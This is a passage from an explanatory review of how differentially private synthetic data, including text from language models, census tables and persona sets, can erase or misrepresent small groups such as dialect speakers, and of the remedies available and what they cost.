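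Apple protects users by adding noise to the reports their devices send. For a related feature, which creates custom emoji from short descriptions, devices sometimes send a random answer instead of the true one. Apple sets the rate of random answers so that a term becomes discoverable only after hundreds of people use it, and it uses the same system to set the noise for emails.

Randomising every report requires much more noise than randomising only the total. In a simplified example, Apple asks 10,000 devices whether the dialect email is the closest match. A device whose true answer is yes reports yes three times in four, and a device whose true answer is no reports yes one time in four, which corresponds to an epsilon of 1.1. Apple can correct for the average number of false answers, but its estimate of the number of dialect users will still have a standard deviation of about 87, so it could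 not detect five dialect users or even fifty.

Apple presents this as a benefit, since it guarantees that nobody discovers unique or rare prompts. Apple also says it wants synthetic emails on the most common topics. A method designed this way can't be expected to represent a rare dialect, and Apple reports no results by language or dialect.

### How the model's assumptions fill the gap

The US census algorithm created residents of many different kinds when it added noise to empty categories, but Private Evolution rarely brings back a group it has lost. Once the dialect message is gone, the next round contains only variations of standard-language messages, and rephrasing these rarely produces dialect. The five dialect speakers' messages still count as votes, which now go to the standard messages closest in topic. Their votes therefore help produce a final file that has the right number of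 messages about tennis or hospital appointments, all in the standard language.

The language model's training therefore determines what appears where the private data has no detectable influence. The original paper on Private Evolution states that the method assumes the model has a reasonable chance of producing something close to the private data without having seen it. *MAPLE* (2026) shows that when this assumption fails, the method needs many more rounds to reach acceptable quality. For example, if the first proposals are about pizza, rephrasing them repeatedly is unlikely to produce reviews of Chinese or Japanese restaurants. Every extra round either uses more of the privacy budget or requires more noise.

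A dialect may be harder to recover than a cuisine. A developer who knows that some reviews concern Japanese restaurants can ask for them, and Xie and colleagues included the type of business in their prompts, treating it as public information. But she won't ask for a dialect if she doesn't know it is present. If she does ask, the model will write the dialect as its own training data represented it, which may differ from how these five people write. The embedding can also hide the difference if it places messages mainly by topic, because a private message in dialect about tennis may then be closer to a standard message about tennis than to a dialect message about cooking.

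A third method has a similar tendency. Amin, Bie and colleagues (2024), in *Private prediction for large-scale synthetic text generation*, put private texts directly into a language model's prompt and choose each next token in a differentially private way. Tokens that the model could have predicted without the private texts use none of the privacy budget. This saves a great deal of the budget for standard phrasing, but a dialect's distinctive words still draw on it.

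### What recent systems measured

Most evaluations of private text generators report only average quality. Xie and colleagues tested Private Evolution on business reviews, reviews of scientific papers and medical abstracts, at epsilons of 1, 2 and 4. Its output was sometimes at least as useful as text from private fine-tuning of the same model, and stronger models improved it further. They measured accuracy on later tasks and similarity to the real texts, both over the whole dataset. A generator that replaced every dialect message with a standard one could score well on both measures. *SynthTextEval* (2025), a software package, allows a finer check by testing whether models trained on synthetic text work equally well for different groups.

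The closest study on languages is *Differential Privacy, Linguistic Fairness, and Training Data Influence*, in which Rust and Søgaard (2023) argue that privacy and equal performance across languages are compatible in principle. They prove this for a model that represents a sentence identically in every language and is trained on texts that all exist in every language. Such a model would work equally well for all of them, and nobody could tell which language a piece of information came from. But an attacker could still extract a social security number the model had learned, so this is not the protection most people would want. Rust and Søgaard acknowledge that real models and datasets rarely meet these conditions.

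The researchers privately fine-tuned a multilingual model to label parts of speech and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used the same number of translated sentences in each of seven languages, which helped isolate the effect of privacy but removed the imbalance that puts small languages at risk. On the second task, they found no settings at an epsilon of 1 that did substantially better than guessing. They did not test text generation.

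Besides losing accuracy, unusual texts may get less privacy protection. Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026), in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, tried to detect whether particular texts had been among the originals used to make synthetic data. They used four datasets and three kinds of generator, including private fine-tuning and a method based on prompting. They compared randomly chosen texts with two kinds of high-risk text, those least like the rest and those with rare labels.

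Without differential privacy, high-risk texts were hardly easier to detect than random ones, because both were badly exposed. The best attack on the high-risk texts identified 34% to 61% of those that had been used, while wrongly flagging fewer than 5% of those that had not. Differential privacy reduced the detection rate to at most 18%, compared with 5% for guessing. But it protected random texts more, so the high-risk texts were easier to detect at every epsilon tested. About 40% of the remaining risk fell on a tenth of the texts. These results are consistent with the formal guarantee, which limits the risk for everyone but doesn't promise equal protection below that limit.

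No feature of a text predicted whether it would be in that tenth, and the texts most at risk differed between generators. A developer therefore can't find the exposed writers by looking for unusual messages in the original data, and has to test each synthetic release. Sun and colleagues defined their high-risk texts by statistical rarity, so nobody has yet measured whether speakers of a minority dialect or language are among those who remain exposed.

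## Minority values and opinions in models trained on synthetic text

People can express an unusual opinion in standard language, so a generator may lose a group's dialect but keep its views, or the reverse. After a language model's initial training, developers train it further to answer questions well. A group's values can reach the model at this stage through three sources, all of which developers can replace with synthetic text. Users' instructions determine which questions the model practises on. Preference judgments, in which people choose the better of two answers, determine which answers the training rewards. Descriptions of people, known as personas, determine whose point of view a model takes when it writes more training data.

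### Synthetic instructions

Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, set out to protect what people type into a chatbot. In a public collection of about 12,500 instructions, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 flagged possibly sensitive details in more than a fifth. When the researchers checked samples by hand, between 21% and 41% of the flagged details really were sensitive, depending on the type. Companies often show such instructions to workers who write or rate answers. Training the final model privately would not protect users from those workers, so the researchers replace the instructions before anyone reads them:

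1. They start from a million real conversations and keep the first instruction of each one in English. They drop instructions that a moderation filter flagged, along with duplicates and odd repetitions, and use 180,000 of the rest for training.
2. They fine-tune LLaMA, a language model from Meta, on these instructions with differential privacy and have it write a million synthetic ones.
3. They sort the synthetic instructions into 1,000 clusters by content. Each real instruction votes for the nearest cluster, and the researchers add noise with a standard deviation of 10 to every count.
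4. They sample 180,000 synthetic instructions so that each cluster's share matches its noisy count.
5. GPT-3.5 writes an answer to each one, and the researchers train a new model on the pairs.

The procedure has an epsilon of 5.98, which applies to each instruction, not to each user.

Small groups can drop out of the data at several points. The first step removed about a fifth of the instructions because they were in other languages, before any privacy method was applied. In the second step, a low clipping limit shortened the synthetic instructions, which could remove the background that someone in an unusual situation has to explain.

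The noise in the votes does little harm because the average cluster gets 180 votes. The coarseness of the clusters could do more. For example, a cluster of health questions might get 500 real votes, 50 of them from members of a religious minority who ask about taking medicine while fasting. If the private generator rarely wrote such questions, they might make up only 2% of the cluster's synthetic instructions. The method samples at random within each cluster, so it would keep about 500 health questions, of which only about 10 would be about fasting.

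The paper prints three examples from the cluster with the fewest votes: a line of Thai, two hash signs and a line of Chinese. Dropping them was correct here because the real data contained only English. But a language with only a handful of real users would also get few votes, so it could be dropped too.

Even if the question about fasting is kept through every step, the new model learns GPT-3.5's answer to it. GPT-3.5 also wrote the answers to the real instructions that the researchers used for comparison, so their experiment can't measure whether users' values are preserved. In a second experiment, they used reinforcement learning, which trains a model to produce answers that score well. The scores came from an existing model trained on public preference data, so the private users didn't influence the scores either.

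### Synthetic preference judgments

Gao and Yang (2026), in *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment*, present what they believe is the first method for generating private synthetic preference data. They assume that each answer has a score r, and that the probability of someone preferring answer A to answer B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

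This is the Bradley–Terry model, which developers commonly use for such data. Because people disagree, one set of scores can't fit everyone, so the method learns several:

1. It represents each real judgment by the difference between the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers, and privately reduces this to 20 numbers.
2. It privately sorts the judgments into five clusters. People with similar tastes should end up together, because their differences point in similar directions.
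3. It trains a separate scoring model on each cluster with DP-SGD.
4. For each of many public prompts, a language model writes five answers. The method picks a cluster at random, in proportion to its size, and records that cluster's highest-scoring answer as preferred and its lowest-scoring one as rejected.

Before the third step, the method discards every cluster with less than a ninth (about 11%) of the judgments. Training uses each judgment in a small cluster more often, so hiding it takes more noise, and the cut-off limits that noise. In one dataset of 14,167 judgments, a cluster needs about 1,574 to be kept. If a minority with distinctive preferences supplies 5% of the judgments, it can't have its own cluster. The method either discards its judgments along with their cluster or mixes them into a larger one.

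In a larger cluster, the fourth step can remove the minority's view completely. Suppose 75% of the people in a cluster prefer a blunt answer and 25% prefer a deferential one. The fitted scores differ by ln 3, or about 1.1, which correctly represents the 75/25 split. But the method always labels the highest-scoring answer as preferred, so the synthetic data favours the blunt answer every time the two are compared. Taori and Hashimoto, in *Data Feedback Loops*, found that the growth of bias is closely linked to whether a model's outputs behave like samples from its training data. Choosing the preferred answer at random, using the fitted probabilities, would have preserved the 25%.

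Gao and Yang could not check whether their clusters match real social groups, because the datasets don't record who made the judgments, so they simulated two groups. GPT-4 answered each prompt once for a primary-school pupil and once for a doctoral student in the field, and each simulated group preferred its own kind of answer. The clusters separated the groups well: 93% of one cluster and 96% of the other came from a single group. But this test used no privacy noise, and differences over religion or politics are usually subtler than the difference between a children's explanation and a specialist's.

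### Personas built from census tables

The chip maker NVIDIA publishes synthetic people for use in AI training. Its first set, *Nemotron-Personas* (2025), combined US census data with research on names and personality traits. *Nemotron-Personas-USA* (2025) describes 6 million synthetic Americans from every state, and *Nemotron-Personas-Brazil* (2026) describes another 6 million synthetic people based on Brazilian census and labour statistics. The collection now covers seven countries and has about 53 million personas, according to Meyer and Corneil's *Designing Nemotron-Personas*. NVIDIA also uses them to train its own Nemotron models. A preview version of Meyer and Corneil's article, NVIDIA's *Inside Nemotron-Personas*, lists general chat and safety refusals among the uses, so the personas may affect how the models respond to sensitive questions.

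Matching personas to census tables gives the right number of people by age, place or occupation. Without that check, a language model asked to invent Brazilians might write mostly about young professionals in São Paulo. But census tables don't record opinions. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 50 speak a minority language, of whom 30 want schools to teach in it and 20 prefer that their children be taught in the majority language. A persona file based on the town's census would include 50 minority-language speakers. If the language model that fills in their views associates the minority with language activism, all 50 will want minority-language schools. The file will then omit the view held by the other 20, even though its population shares are exact.

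In its description of the extended Japanese set, NVIDIA says that the personas cover only adults, and that it was limited by the available data and by how complex a model it could reasonably build. The set therefore probably misses some relationships between attributes, as other synthetic tables do.

Privacy noise in the census tables is a smaller concern here, because even perfectly accurate tables would not include the views of the 50 people in the example.

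### How models speak for groups

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, tested what models write when they take on an identity. The team recruited 3,200 people in the US and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. For each identity, some participants answered as members of the group, and others who were not members answered as if they were. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two smaller open models answered the same questions from the perspective of a person with that identity. The researchers collected 100 free-text answers per identity from each source.

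They then used six measures of similarity to test whether the models' answers were closer to the group's own answers or to the outsiders' imitations. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons for each group on the question of what it is like to have a given identity in American society. The models were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of the 24 for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On two political questions, the same was true in 15 of 48 comparisons for White people, 27 for people with impaired vision, 32 for non-binary people and 26 for women. When speaking about immigration as someone with impaired vision, GPT-4 dwelt on being unable to see pictures of crowds at the border.

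White people had the strongest result on the first question, so a group's size doesn't explain this pattern. The researchers suspect that models imitate outsiders when outsiders mention an identity more often than members do. White Americans rarely remark on being White, and other people write a great deal about non-binary people. The researchers found no such effect in tasks with a narrower range of answers, such as judging whether a message is offensive.

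All four models' answers also varied less than people's for nearly every identity and measure. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 typically covered only three. This flattening affected majorities too, though Wang and colleagues argue that it does more harm to groups that others have long portrayed as all alike. For example, the models tended to write that non-binary people struggle to have their pronouns respected, while non-binary participants described a mixture of pronouns and experiences.

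Wang and colleagues blame the standard training objective, cross-entropy, for rewarding the most likely text. This can't be the whole explanation, because cross-entropy is lowest when a model's probabilities match the real frequencies. If 60% of a group held some view, a model that had learned this and sampled its answers accordingly would express the view 60% of the time. A model may not learn these frequencies, because web text rarely identifies its authors. Later training to give approved answers can also narrow the range of views, and the researchers suspect that it made the two GPT models' answers especially uniform.

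Simple remedies helped only in part. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, turned GPT-4's text into nonsense before its answers became as varied as people's. Replacing the label "Black man" or "Black woman" with a name common in that group usually brought the answers closer to those of actual group members, but the same change improved the answers less for White people.

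The GPT models in the study date from June 2023, so its numbers may not apply to current models. Wang and colleagues expect the problems to last as long as developers train on text that doesn't record who wrote it. If developers train on such answers, the next model learns from their narrower range.

### Repeated training on synthetic data

Even a perfect generator can lose a small group if each new model learns only from the previous model's output. For example, a file of 10,000 messages might include five in a dialect, and a generator might draw each new file of 10,000 at random according to the shares in the previous file. The expected number of dialect messages stays at five, but the actual number drifts, and once it reaches zero it stays there. The dialect has a 21% chance of disappearing within five rounds and a 42% chance within ten. A group with 500 messages would almost certainly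 survive ten rounds.

Real generators also make systematic errors. In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained chains of image generators, each on the output of the one before, and trained classifiers on the images. With celebrity photos grouped by gender, the minority's share eventually fell to 0%. But the outcome was hard to predict. With another set of faces, covering seven racial categories, the images deteriorated badly while the balance between groups remained.

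When real images made up half of the training data, the decline was much slower. But the researchers also modelled what happens if people leave a service that works badly for them. They chose the real images in each round according to the previous models' output, so a group the models handled badly supplied fewer of the new real examples. Under this assumption, adding real data can widen the gap between groups.

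In *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026) ran a similar test with text. They trained a small language model on 27,752 real biographies covering 28 professions, then trained it for five rounds on biographies it had written. In one version the model continued the openings of real biographies, and in the other it wrote new ones after seeing three real examples. After each round, they tested how well it recognised people's professions from real biographies. The gap score in the table combines the differences between men and women across professions, and a higher score means more inequality. MMLU is a general knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%.

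| Round | Gap, continued openings | Accuracy | MMLU | Gap, three examples | Accuracy | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real data only | 13.2 | 80% | 42% | 13.2 | 80% | 42% |
| 1 | 15.8 | 81% | 42% | 16.4 | 79% | 41% |
| 3 | 15.9 | 80% | 36% | 15.6 | 78% | 29% |
| 5 | 19.4 | 77% | 32% | 13.5 | 72% | 25% |

In the first version the gap grew by almost half. Stereotypes became stronger, with the model getting better at recognising female nurses relative to male ones, and male professors relative to female ones. In the second version the gap rose and then fell back nearly to where it started, while the model became much worse at everything. As with the classifiers trained on tables, a smaller gap can mean that a model performs badly for everyone.

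Proskurina and colleagues conclude that fairness deteriorates before the usual signs of decline appear. The first round supports this, since the gap grew while general knowledge barely changed. Their other evidence, that the model kept getting better at predicting its training text, is weaker because that text was increasingly the model's own and so easier to predict. When they restarted from the same model in every round instead of continuing with the previous round's model, the gap still ended up higher, at about 18 or 19, so the synthetic text itself seems to cause some of the harm. The experiment compared men and women, so it doesn't test what happens to a small minority.

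Several studies since 2023 have found that keeping enough real data in the mixture prevents or limits the general decline. Researchers have also proposed keeping all earlier data, real and synthetic, and adding each new round to it. *From Collapse to Improvement* (2026) shows mathematically that accumulating data this way can't make a model better from one round to the next. For a small group, it could preserve whatever the first synthetic file contained but not restore what that file had lost.

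Real data would protect the dialect in the example. If half of each new file were fresh real messages, each round would add 2.5 dialect messages on average, so the dialect could never disappear for good. But each new use of the same people's messages uses up some of the privacy budget, so an organisation with a small budget has a reason to avoid adding real data.

### Separating the effect of privacy from that of synthesis

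A model trained on private synthetic text may misrepresent a group because of the privacy protection or because a language model generated the text. Separating these causes requires testing real and synthetic data, each with and without differential privacy. Gao and Yang tested all four combinations. The table shows the percentage of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the answer that people had preferred in the original data.

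| Task | Real, no privacy | Real, ε = 2 | Synthetic, no privacy | Synthetic, ε = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions to an assistant | 8.2 | 6.2 | 12.4 | 11.0 |
| Helpful and harmless answers | 38.7 | 37.0 | 57.5 | 56.5 |
| Summaries | 64.5 | 62.0 | 72.2 | 68.5 |

Privacy lowered the results by 1 to 4 points, and switching to synthetic data raised them by 4 to 19. Much of that gain came from the model that wrote the synthetic answers. On the first task, at an epsilon of 4, the model trained privately on the original data won 6.1% of comparisons, and the model trained on synthetic data won 11.9%. When the researchers repeated the private training with answers from the same writing model, the win rate rose to 9.5%, which closed more than half of the gap.

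When the researchers trained a larger model, the choice of which model wrote the synthetic answers affected the win rate far more than privacy protection did. Answers from a Qwen model led to a win rate of 61.5% without privacy protection and 60.3% at an epsilon of 4. With answers from a Llama model, the rates were 44.1% and 42.3%. When the researchers trained directly on the real data, the same epsilon lowered the win rate by 13 points.

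In Yu and colleagues' main experiment, GPT-4 rated the new model's answers above a baseline's 68.9% of the time after non-private training on real instructions, 60.7% after private training on them, and 67.8% after training on private synthetic instructions. The experiment did not test synthetic instructions made without privacy protection. Their reinforcement learning experiment did, but it left out private training on real instructions.

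These are averages, and the judge was a language model, GPT-4o. If it tends to prefer majority views, a model that has lost a minority's views could even score higher. The most relevant comparison for small groups is in the hospital notes that Ramesh and colleagues studied. The racial gap in missed diagnoses grew slightly with synthetic notes and much more with private ones. That study covered only three of the conditions, and it measured diagnoses rather than values or opinions.

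None of these experiments compares the four conditions on a group's values. Wang and colleagues compared models with people, and Proskurina and colleagues compared real with synthetic training text, but neither used differential privacy. There is therefore some direct evidence about how synthesis affects the way models portray groups, but the effect of privacy on minority opinions is inferred from how clipping, noise and cut-offs work.

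That inference depends on the group's size. For a group with many thousands of judgments and an epsilon of several units, the writing model probably matters more than the noise. For a group with only a few dozen judgments, privacy protection may remove almost all trace of its views and the writing model may replace them with others, so both contribute to the result. A direct test would be to train one model under each of the four conditions, using data that record people's group membership, and compare the models' answers with those of group members who were not in the data.

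### Can synthetic data add missing voices?

The argument in favour is that real data already leaves people out, so faithful copies would too. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) argues that a suitably constrained generator can produce fair data from unfair data, and that a publisher could then guarantee that any model trained on it is fair. NVIDIA offers its personas partly to make up for missing data and bias. For Brazil, it notes that much of today's high-quality training data is centred on English or not available for commercial use.

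The argument is sound for some purposes. A developer can ask for more conversations in Brazilian Portuguese, or more personas of farm workers, and can check the language and the occupations against outside facts. Detailed personas also make a model's output more varied. Wang and colleagues found that random personas, with details like a pet's name or a favourite meal, usually produced a wider range of answers than personas based on race, gender or age. Wyllie and colleagues found that deliberately balanced samples usually preserved more of the minority in their chains of generators.

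Extra synthetic records give a group more weight in the data but add no information about its opinions. If 30 of 50 real members of a group support a policy, the estimate of 60% has a standard error of about 7 percentage points. A generator can turn the 50 records into 5,000, and an analyst who mistook these for real people would calculate a standard error of 0.7 points. The true uncertainty would still be about 7 points, plus any error the generator introduced. If the real data include no members of the group, all 5,000 opinions come from the generating model's earlier training. Wang and colleagues note that 37% of the world's population has never used the internet, so for many groups that training may include little text written by members.

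NVIDIA checks its American personas against census distributions. This can confirm that a group has the right number of personas, but checking whether those personas hold the group's views would require asking its members.

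## Ways to keep data on small groups accurate, and what they cost

An organisation can try to keep a small group's data accurate at almost every stage, from dividing the privacy budget to adjusting a finished classifier, but doing so usually has drawbacks. Fitting a separate generator to each group can make the whole dataset less accurate when privacy protection is strong, and discarding records from the larger groups weakens the privacy guarantee for the smallest. The remedies below also have drawbacks, and few have been in use for long.

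### Giving small groups more of the privacy budget

Suppose the hypothetical hospital publishes ten tables with a total privacy budget, or epsilon, of 1. If it splits the budget equally, privacy noise gives the minority's diabetes rate an error of about 5.4 percentage points. If it gives half of the budget to the table of language by diabetes, the error falls to about 1.1 points. Splitting the other half among the remaining nine tables raises the noise on each of their counts from 14 to 25.

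The hospital could avoid this by using an epsilon of 0.5 for the minority's cells in that table and 0.1 for everything else. Each patient belongs to one language group, so the majority's counts would not get noisier. But the 200 minority speakers would have a weaker privacy guarantee than everyone else, and their rare records already make them easier to identify.

The US Census Bureau shifted its privacy budget towards small groups in a set of 2020 census tables on about 300 detailed ethnic groups, such as Lebanese and Jamaican, and 1,187 American Indian and Alaska Native tribes and villages. *SafeTab-P* (Haney, Berghel and colleagues, 2025) describes the algorithm, which has a separate budget for each level of group and type of place. The tables also cover broader "regional" groups, such as Caribbean or Polynesian. According to the Census Bureau's *What You Should Know About the Upcoming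 Detailed Demographic and Housing Characteristics* (2023), a regional group's published count should, in 95% of cases, be within 50 people of the true count in any area, and a detailed group's within 3 people in the nation or a state and 11 in smaller areas.

The smaller margins use much more of the privacy budget. Under the noise formula given earlier for TopDown, cutting the margin from 50 to 11 uses about 20 times as much, and cutting it to 3 uses nearly 280 times as much, assuming each person affects the same number of counts. The detailed groups include large ones such as German and Mexican, so most of the population gets weaker privacy protection, not just the small groups.

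Users can influence these choices. According to the Census Bureau's *New Data, Guidance on 2020 Census Household Data*, the Bureau raised the confidence level for its margins of error from 90% to 95% after users commented on a test version of the household tables for the same groups. If the margins stayed the same, this change reduced the noise by about a sixth and used about 40% more privacy budget.

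### Publishing detail only where a group is large enough

The same tables give less detail for smaller groups. The algorithm takes a noisy count of the group in an area, compares it with a set of thresholds, and then publishes either a total or a breakdown by sex and age. The table shows the rules for detailed groups in counties, towns, census tracts and tribal areas. The Bureau gives the first two margins of error, and the other two can be calculated the same way.

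| Size of group in the area | What the Bureau publishes | Margin of error for the total |
|---|---|---|
| Under 22 | Nothing | – |
| 22–999 | Total only | 11 |
| 1,000–4,999 | 4 age bands for each sex | 31 |
| 5,000–19,999 | 9 age bands for each sex | 47 |
| 20,000 or more | 23 age bands for each sex | 75 |

The margin grows because the Bureau calculates a larger group's total by adding up its age and sex counts, each with its own noise. But a margin of 75 people is less than 0.4% of a group of 20,000, while a margin of 11 is half of a group of 22.

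These tables include more groups than the 2010 ones, which counted only groups of at least 100 people. The 2020 tables have no minimum for the nation and the states, so a tribe with three members in a state can appear. The Census Bureau's *Data Quality for Detailed Race and Ethnicity Groups* (2023) compares the published counts with the confidential ones. Totals were off by one or two people on average in states and by five to seven in smaller areas, and fewer than 5% of counts were off by more than their target margin.

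The Bureau withheld 95.5% of all possible county totals and 99.2% of those for tribal areas, nearly all of them for groups with no members in the area. Noise would otherwise have produced false residents in almost half of the empty combinations of group and county. The minimum of 22 should reduce this to about 1 in 20,000, so the tables largely avoid the invented residents that TopDown produces.

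The threshold also hides small groups that really are present. If 15 members of a tribe live in a county, the tribe will usually be missing from the county's table, and readers can't tell that county from one where no members live. Noise has about a 12% chance of lifting the count over the threshold, but the published figure is then at least 22, nearly 50% above the true number. Counts just above the threshold will therefore tend to be too high.

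Adding small counts together also adds their noise. Figures in the main census files generally become more accurate as users combine areas, but the Bureau warns that these counts do not. To find the number of Samoans in five Pacific states, it advises adding the five state counts instead of subtracting the other 46 from the national figure. If each count had a margin of error of 3, adding would give a margin of about 7 and subtracting about 21.

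The Census Bureau says it gave less detail on age and sex so that it could publish accurate totals for as many groups as possible. In another brief, it says it also published fewer tables and covered fewer kinds of area because of the risk of disclosure. The tables give no age structure for the smallest groups, so anyone who builds synthetic people from them must borrow one from a larger group.

The 2026 ban prevents the Bureau from using this design's noise in new products. The Bureau could keep the thresholds as a form of coarsening and suppression, but without noise it would probably have to raise them, perhaps back towards 100.

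### Building the correction into the generator

In *Achieving Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Under Rényi Differential Privacy*, Hyrup, Panagiotou and colleagues (2025) built fairness into a private neural generator. Each training batch contains about equal numbers of records from the two protected groups. After ordinary training, a second phase makes the generator's internal representations of the two groups more alike. The aim is to produce data in which the protected attribute is unrelated to any other column.

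The generator was tested on four census datasets, with sex as the protected attribute. With privacy noise at an epsilon of 3, the error rate for guessing a person's sex from the other columns was 68% higher than on real data. Classifiers trained on the synthetic data had an AUROC 10.4% lower than those trained on real data. Without the noise, the AUROC was 10.5% lower, so the noise did not add to the loss.

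This goal conflicts with accuracy for small groups. If the hospital fully met it, both language groups in the file would have the same diabetes rate, so the hospital could not use the file to plan diabetes care for the minority. The file might still suit a model for decisions that should ignore group membership.

Balanced batches may also help a small group less than they seem to. With 200 minority and 9,800 majority patients, each minority record would enter training 49 times as often as each majority record. Using a record more often reveals more about it, so the method has to cap the record's influence on each step more tightly. Under the paper's privacy bound, the cap would be about 49 times lower, which would cancel out the more frequent use for any record that reaches the cap.

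### Publishing the noisy counts and their error

An agency can publish its noisy counts before post-processing and state how much noise it added, so that users can allow for the noise in their decisions. Suppose the health service in the earlier example pays for an interpreter at any clinic with at least 50 minority speakers, and the counts have an epsilon of 0.1. A clinic with 55 speakers has a 30% chance of losing its interpreter because of noise. The noise exceeds 30 people in only 5% of cases, so the health service could withdraw an interpreter only when the published count is more than 30 below the threshold, which means below 20. The risk for the clinic with 55 speakers then falls to 1.5%. But a clinic with 30 speakers, which doesn't qualify, would have an 82% chance of keeping an interpreter, compared with 7% under the simple rule. The health service would therefore spend more on interpreters,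 but the agency wouldn't have to weaken privacy by adding less noise.

Noise also makes relationships in the data look weaker, by a predictable amount. If the number of minority speakers varies between clinics with a standard deviation of 10, and the noise has a standard deviation of 14, a regression on the noisy counts will estimate the effect of that number at about a third of its true size. An analyst who knows the size of the noise can correct this bias by multiplying the estimate by three, but that also triples the uncertainty and doesn't restore the information lost to the noise.

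Such corrections are harder with a finished file like TopDown's, because the fitting step makes the errors depend on the true counts. According to *Disclosure Avoidance for the 2020 Census Demographic and Housing Characteristics File (2023)*, the Bureau can still calculate confidence intervals that include the privacy error because the method is transparent.

Few studies have used the noisy census counts. The main example is Kenny and colleagues' study, which used them to measure bias in the finished counts and also showed how inaccurate the noisy counts are for a single block. The noisy counts are therefore better than the finished ones for estimating averages over many places, but worse for looking up one place.

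### Rerunning an analysis on the real records

With a validation server, a researcher develops an analysis on the synthetic file and submits the code. The data holder runs it on the real records, checks that the output doesn't expose anyone, and returns the result. In principle, this can correct any error the synthetic data causes in the results, even when the generator could not represent the relationship being studied.

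The Census Bureau has offered such checks for its synthetic income file, the SIPP Synthetic Beta, but fewer than a tenth of users had results checked in the first seven years. Most of the wrong conclusions drawn from that file were missed relationships. Validation is less likely to catch these than false findings, because a researcher who finds no relationship in the synthetic file has little reason to ask for a check. A data holder could reduce this problem by running a standard set of analyses for each small group, even if no one requested them.

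Validated results can also expose people. If one researcher learns that 60 of the 200 minority speakers have diabetes, and another learns that 59 of the 199 under the age of 90 do, anyone who sees both results can work out that the one patient aged 90 or over has diabetes. The data holder can refuse to release results for small groups, but then researchers can't check their findings about those groups. Alternatively, it can add noise to every answer. At an epsilon of 0.5 per answer, 20 answers about the same patients would bring the total epsilon to 10.

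Researchers can also work with the confidential records in secure federal research data centres. According to the Census Bureau, reports that outside researchers produce there do not necessarily count as Bureau products under the 2026 order, and the researchers may use other protection methods if they include a disclaimer that the views are their own. Detailed research on small groups may therefore continue in these centres after the public tables lose detail, but only for people with access. This option doesn't help a developer who needs a file to train a model on.

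### Correcting classifiers trained on synthetic data

Once a synthetic file exists, its users can still try to make their classifiers fairer. Angelozzi and Arcolezi tested eight standard corrections at three points in the process:

- **Before training**, a developer can change the data. Reweighing, for example, gives more weight to combinations of group and outcome that are rarer than they would be if the two were unrelated.
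- **During training**, a developer can penalise the classifier for treating the groups differently.
- **After training**, a developer can change the predictions. Reject option classification reverses some decisions near the dividing line, in favour of the disadvantaged group. Equalized odds post-processing changes some predictions at random, at rates chosen to bring the groups' error rates together.

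They used records on 5,050 criminal defendants from COMPAS, 47,621 people from Adult and 16,337 people from a Utah survey, plus 30,000 artificial records. They set aside a fifth of the real records for testing and another fifth for tuning the corrections made after training. They repeated every experiment 20 times, at epsilons from 0.05 to 20. The table compares almost 21,000 pairs of classifiers trained on AIM's synthetic data, one with a correction and one without.

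| Gap between groups | Average change with a correction | Pairs in which the gap shrank |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 11.9 points smaller | 73% |
| Share of positive predictions | 8.8 points smaller | 74% |
| Accuracy | 2.0 points larger | 40% |

Corrections after training gave the best balance between accuracy and fairness. On a score combining both, the better of the two methods described above beat the best correction before training in 73% of comparisons and the best one during training in 79%. The average advantage was only 0.02 to 0.03 on a scale where 0 is ideal. Reweighing was the most dependable correction before training but made predictions less accurate. Corrections during training reduced accuracy only slightly but improved fairness less. With MST, corrections narrowed the gaps but couldn't recover information the generator had left out.

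Making the hospital classifier's detection rates equal can add errors. The classifier finds 80 of 100 majority patients with diabetes (80%) and 36 of 60 minority patients with diabetes (60%). A method that uses only the classifier's yes-or-no answers can equalize these rates by missing another 20 majority patients with diabetes, or by flagging a random half of the minority patients the classifier had cleared. The second option would find 12 more people with diabetes but wrongly flag 63 people without it. A method that also uses the classifier's scores could do better if the scores are informative for the minority.

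Tuning on real records creates a privacy problem, because the generator's guarantee doesn't cover the people in the tuning set. When Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned on private synthetic records instead, the same two methods did best, but the noise mattered more at epsilons below 1. The journal's reviewers reproduced Angelozzi and Arcolezi's results with the published code.

All of these tests compared two groups, defined by sex or race, and none of the groups was tiny. A fifth of the hospital's records would include about 40 minority speakers, 12 of them with diabetes, and a correction tuned on 12 people could easily make the results worse.

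### How fairness corrections change privacy

A correction that makes a model give more weight to a small group might also make the group's members easier to identify. In *Auditing Fairness-Privacy Trade-offs*, Suleymanov, Novruzova and colleagues (2026) tested this with models trained on real data. They used ten versions of six public datasets and one artificial dataset, and split each into four subgroups by protected attribute and outcome. For each subgroup, they measured how well an attacker could tell who was in the training data. They adapted one of their three attacks to compare each person only with others in the same subgroup.

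The smallest subgroups were generally the most exposed, with or without a correction. The researchers explain this with an approximation in which one person's effect on the model's predictions for her is inversely proportional to the size of her group. For the hospital's minority speakers, that effect would be 49 times as large as for the majority. None of the five corrections reduced the risk consistently. One applied during training reduced it most for random forests but did poorly with simpler models.

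The corrections changed overall accuracy by only 1 to 3 percentage points, but accuracy for individual subgroups changed by up to 33 points.

Training the models with differential privacy usually reduced the attacks to little better than guessing, but the models lost most of their accuracy on some subgroups. In a bank's marketing data, random forests trained this way became 35 to 40 points less accurate for people with the favourable outcome in both age groups, and slightly more accurate for everyone else. In some other cases, accuracy for people with the favourable outcome fell below 5%, so the model almost never predicted that outcome for them. As in the studies of synthetic tables, gaps between groups could shrink because predictions had become useless for every group.

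One subgroup in the COMPAS data fared badly on both privacy and accuracy. At an epsilon of 3, only one of five corrections left its members' privacy risk close to the level of random guessing, and at an epsilon of 5, none did. The subgroup's accuracy still fell by up to 49 points.

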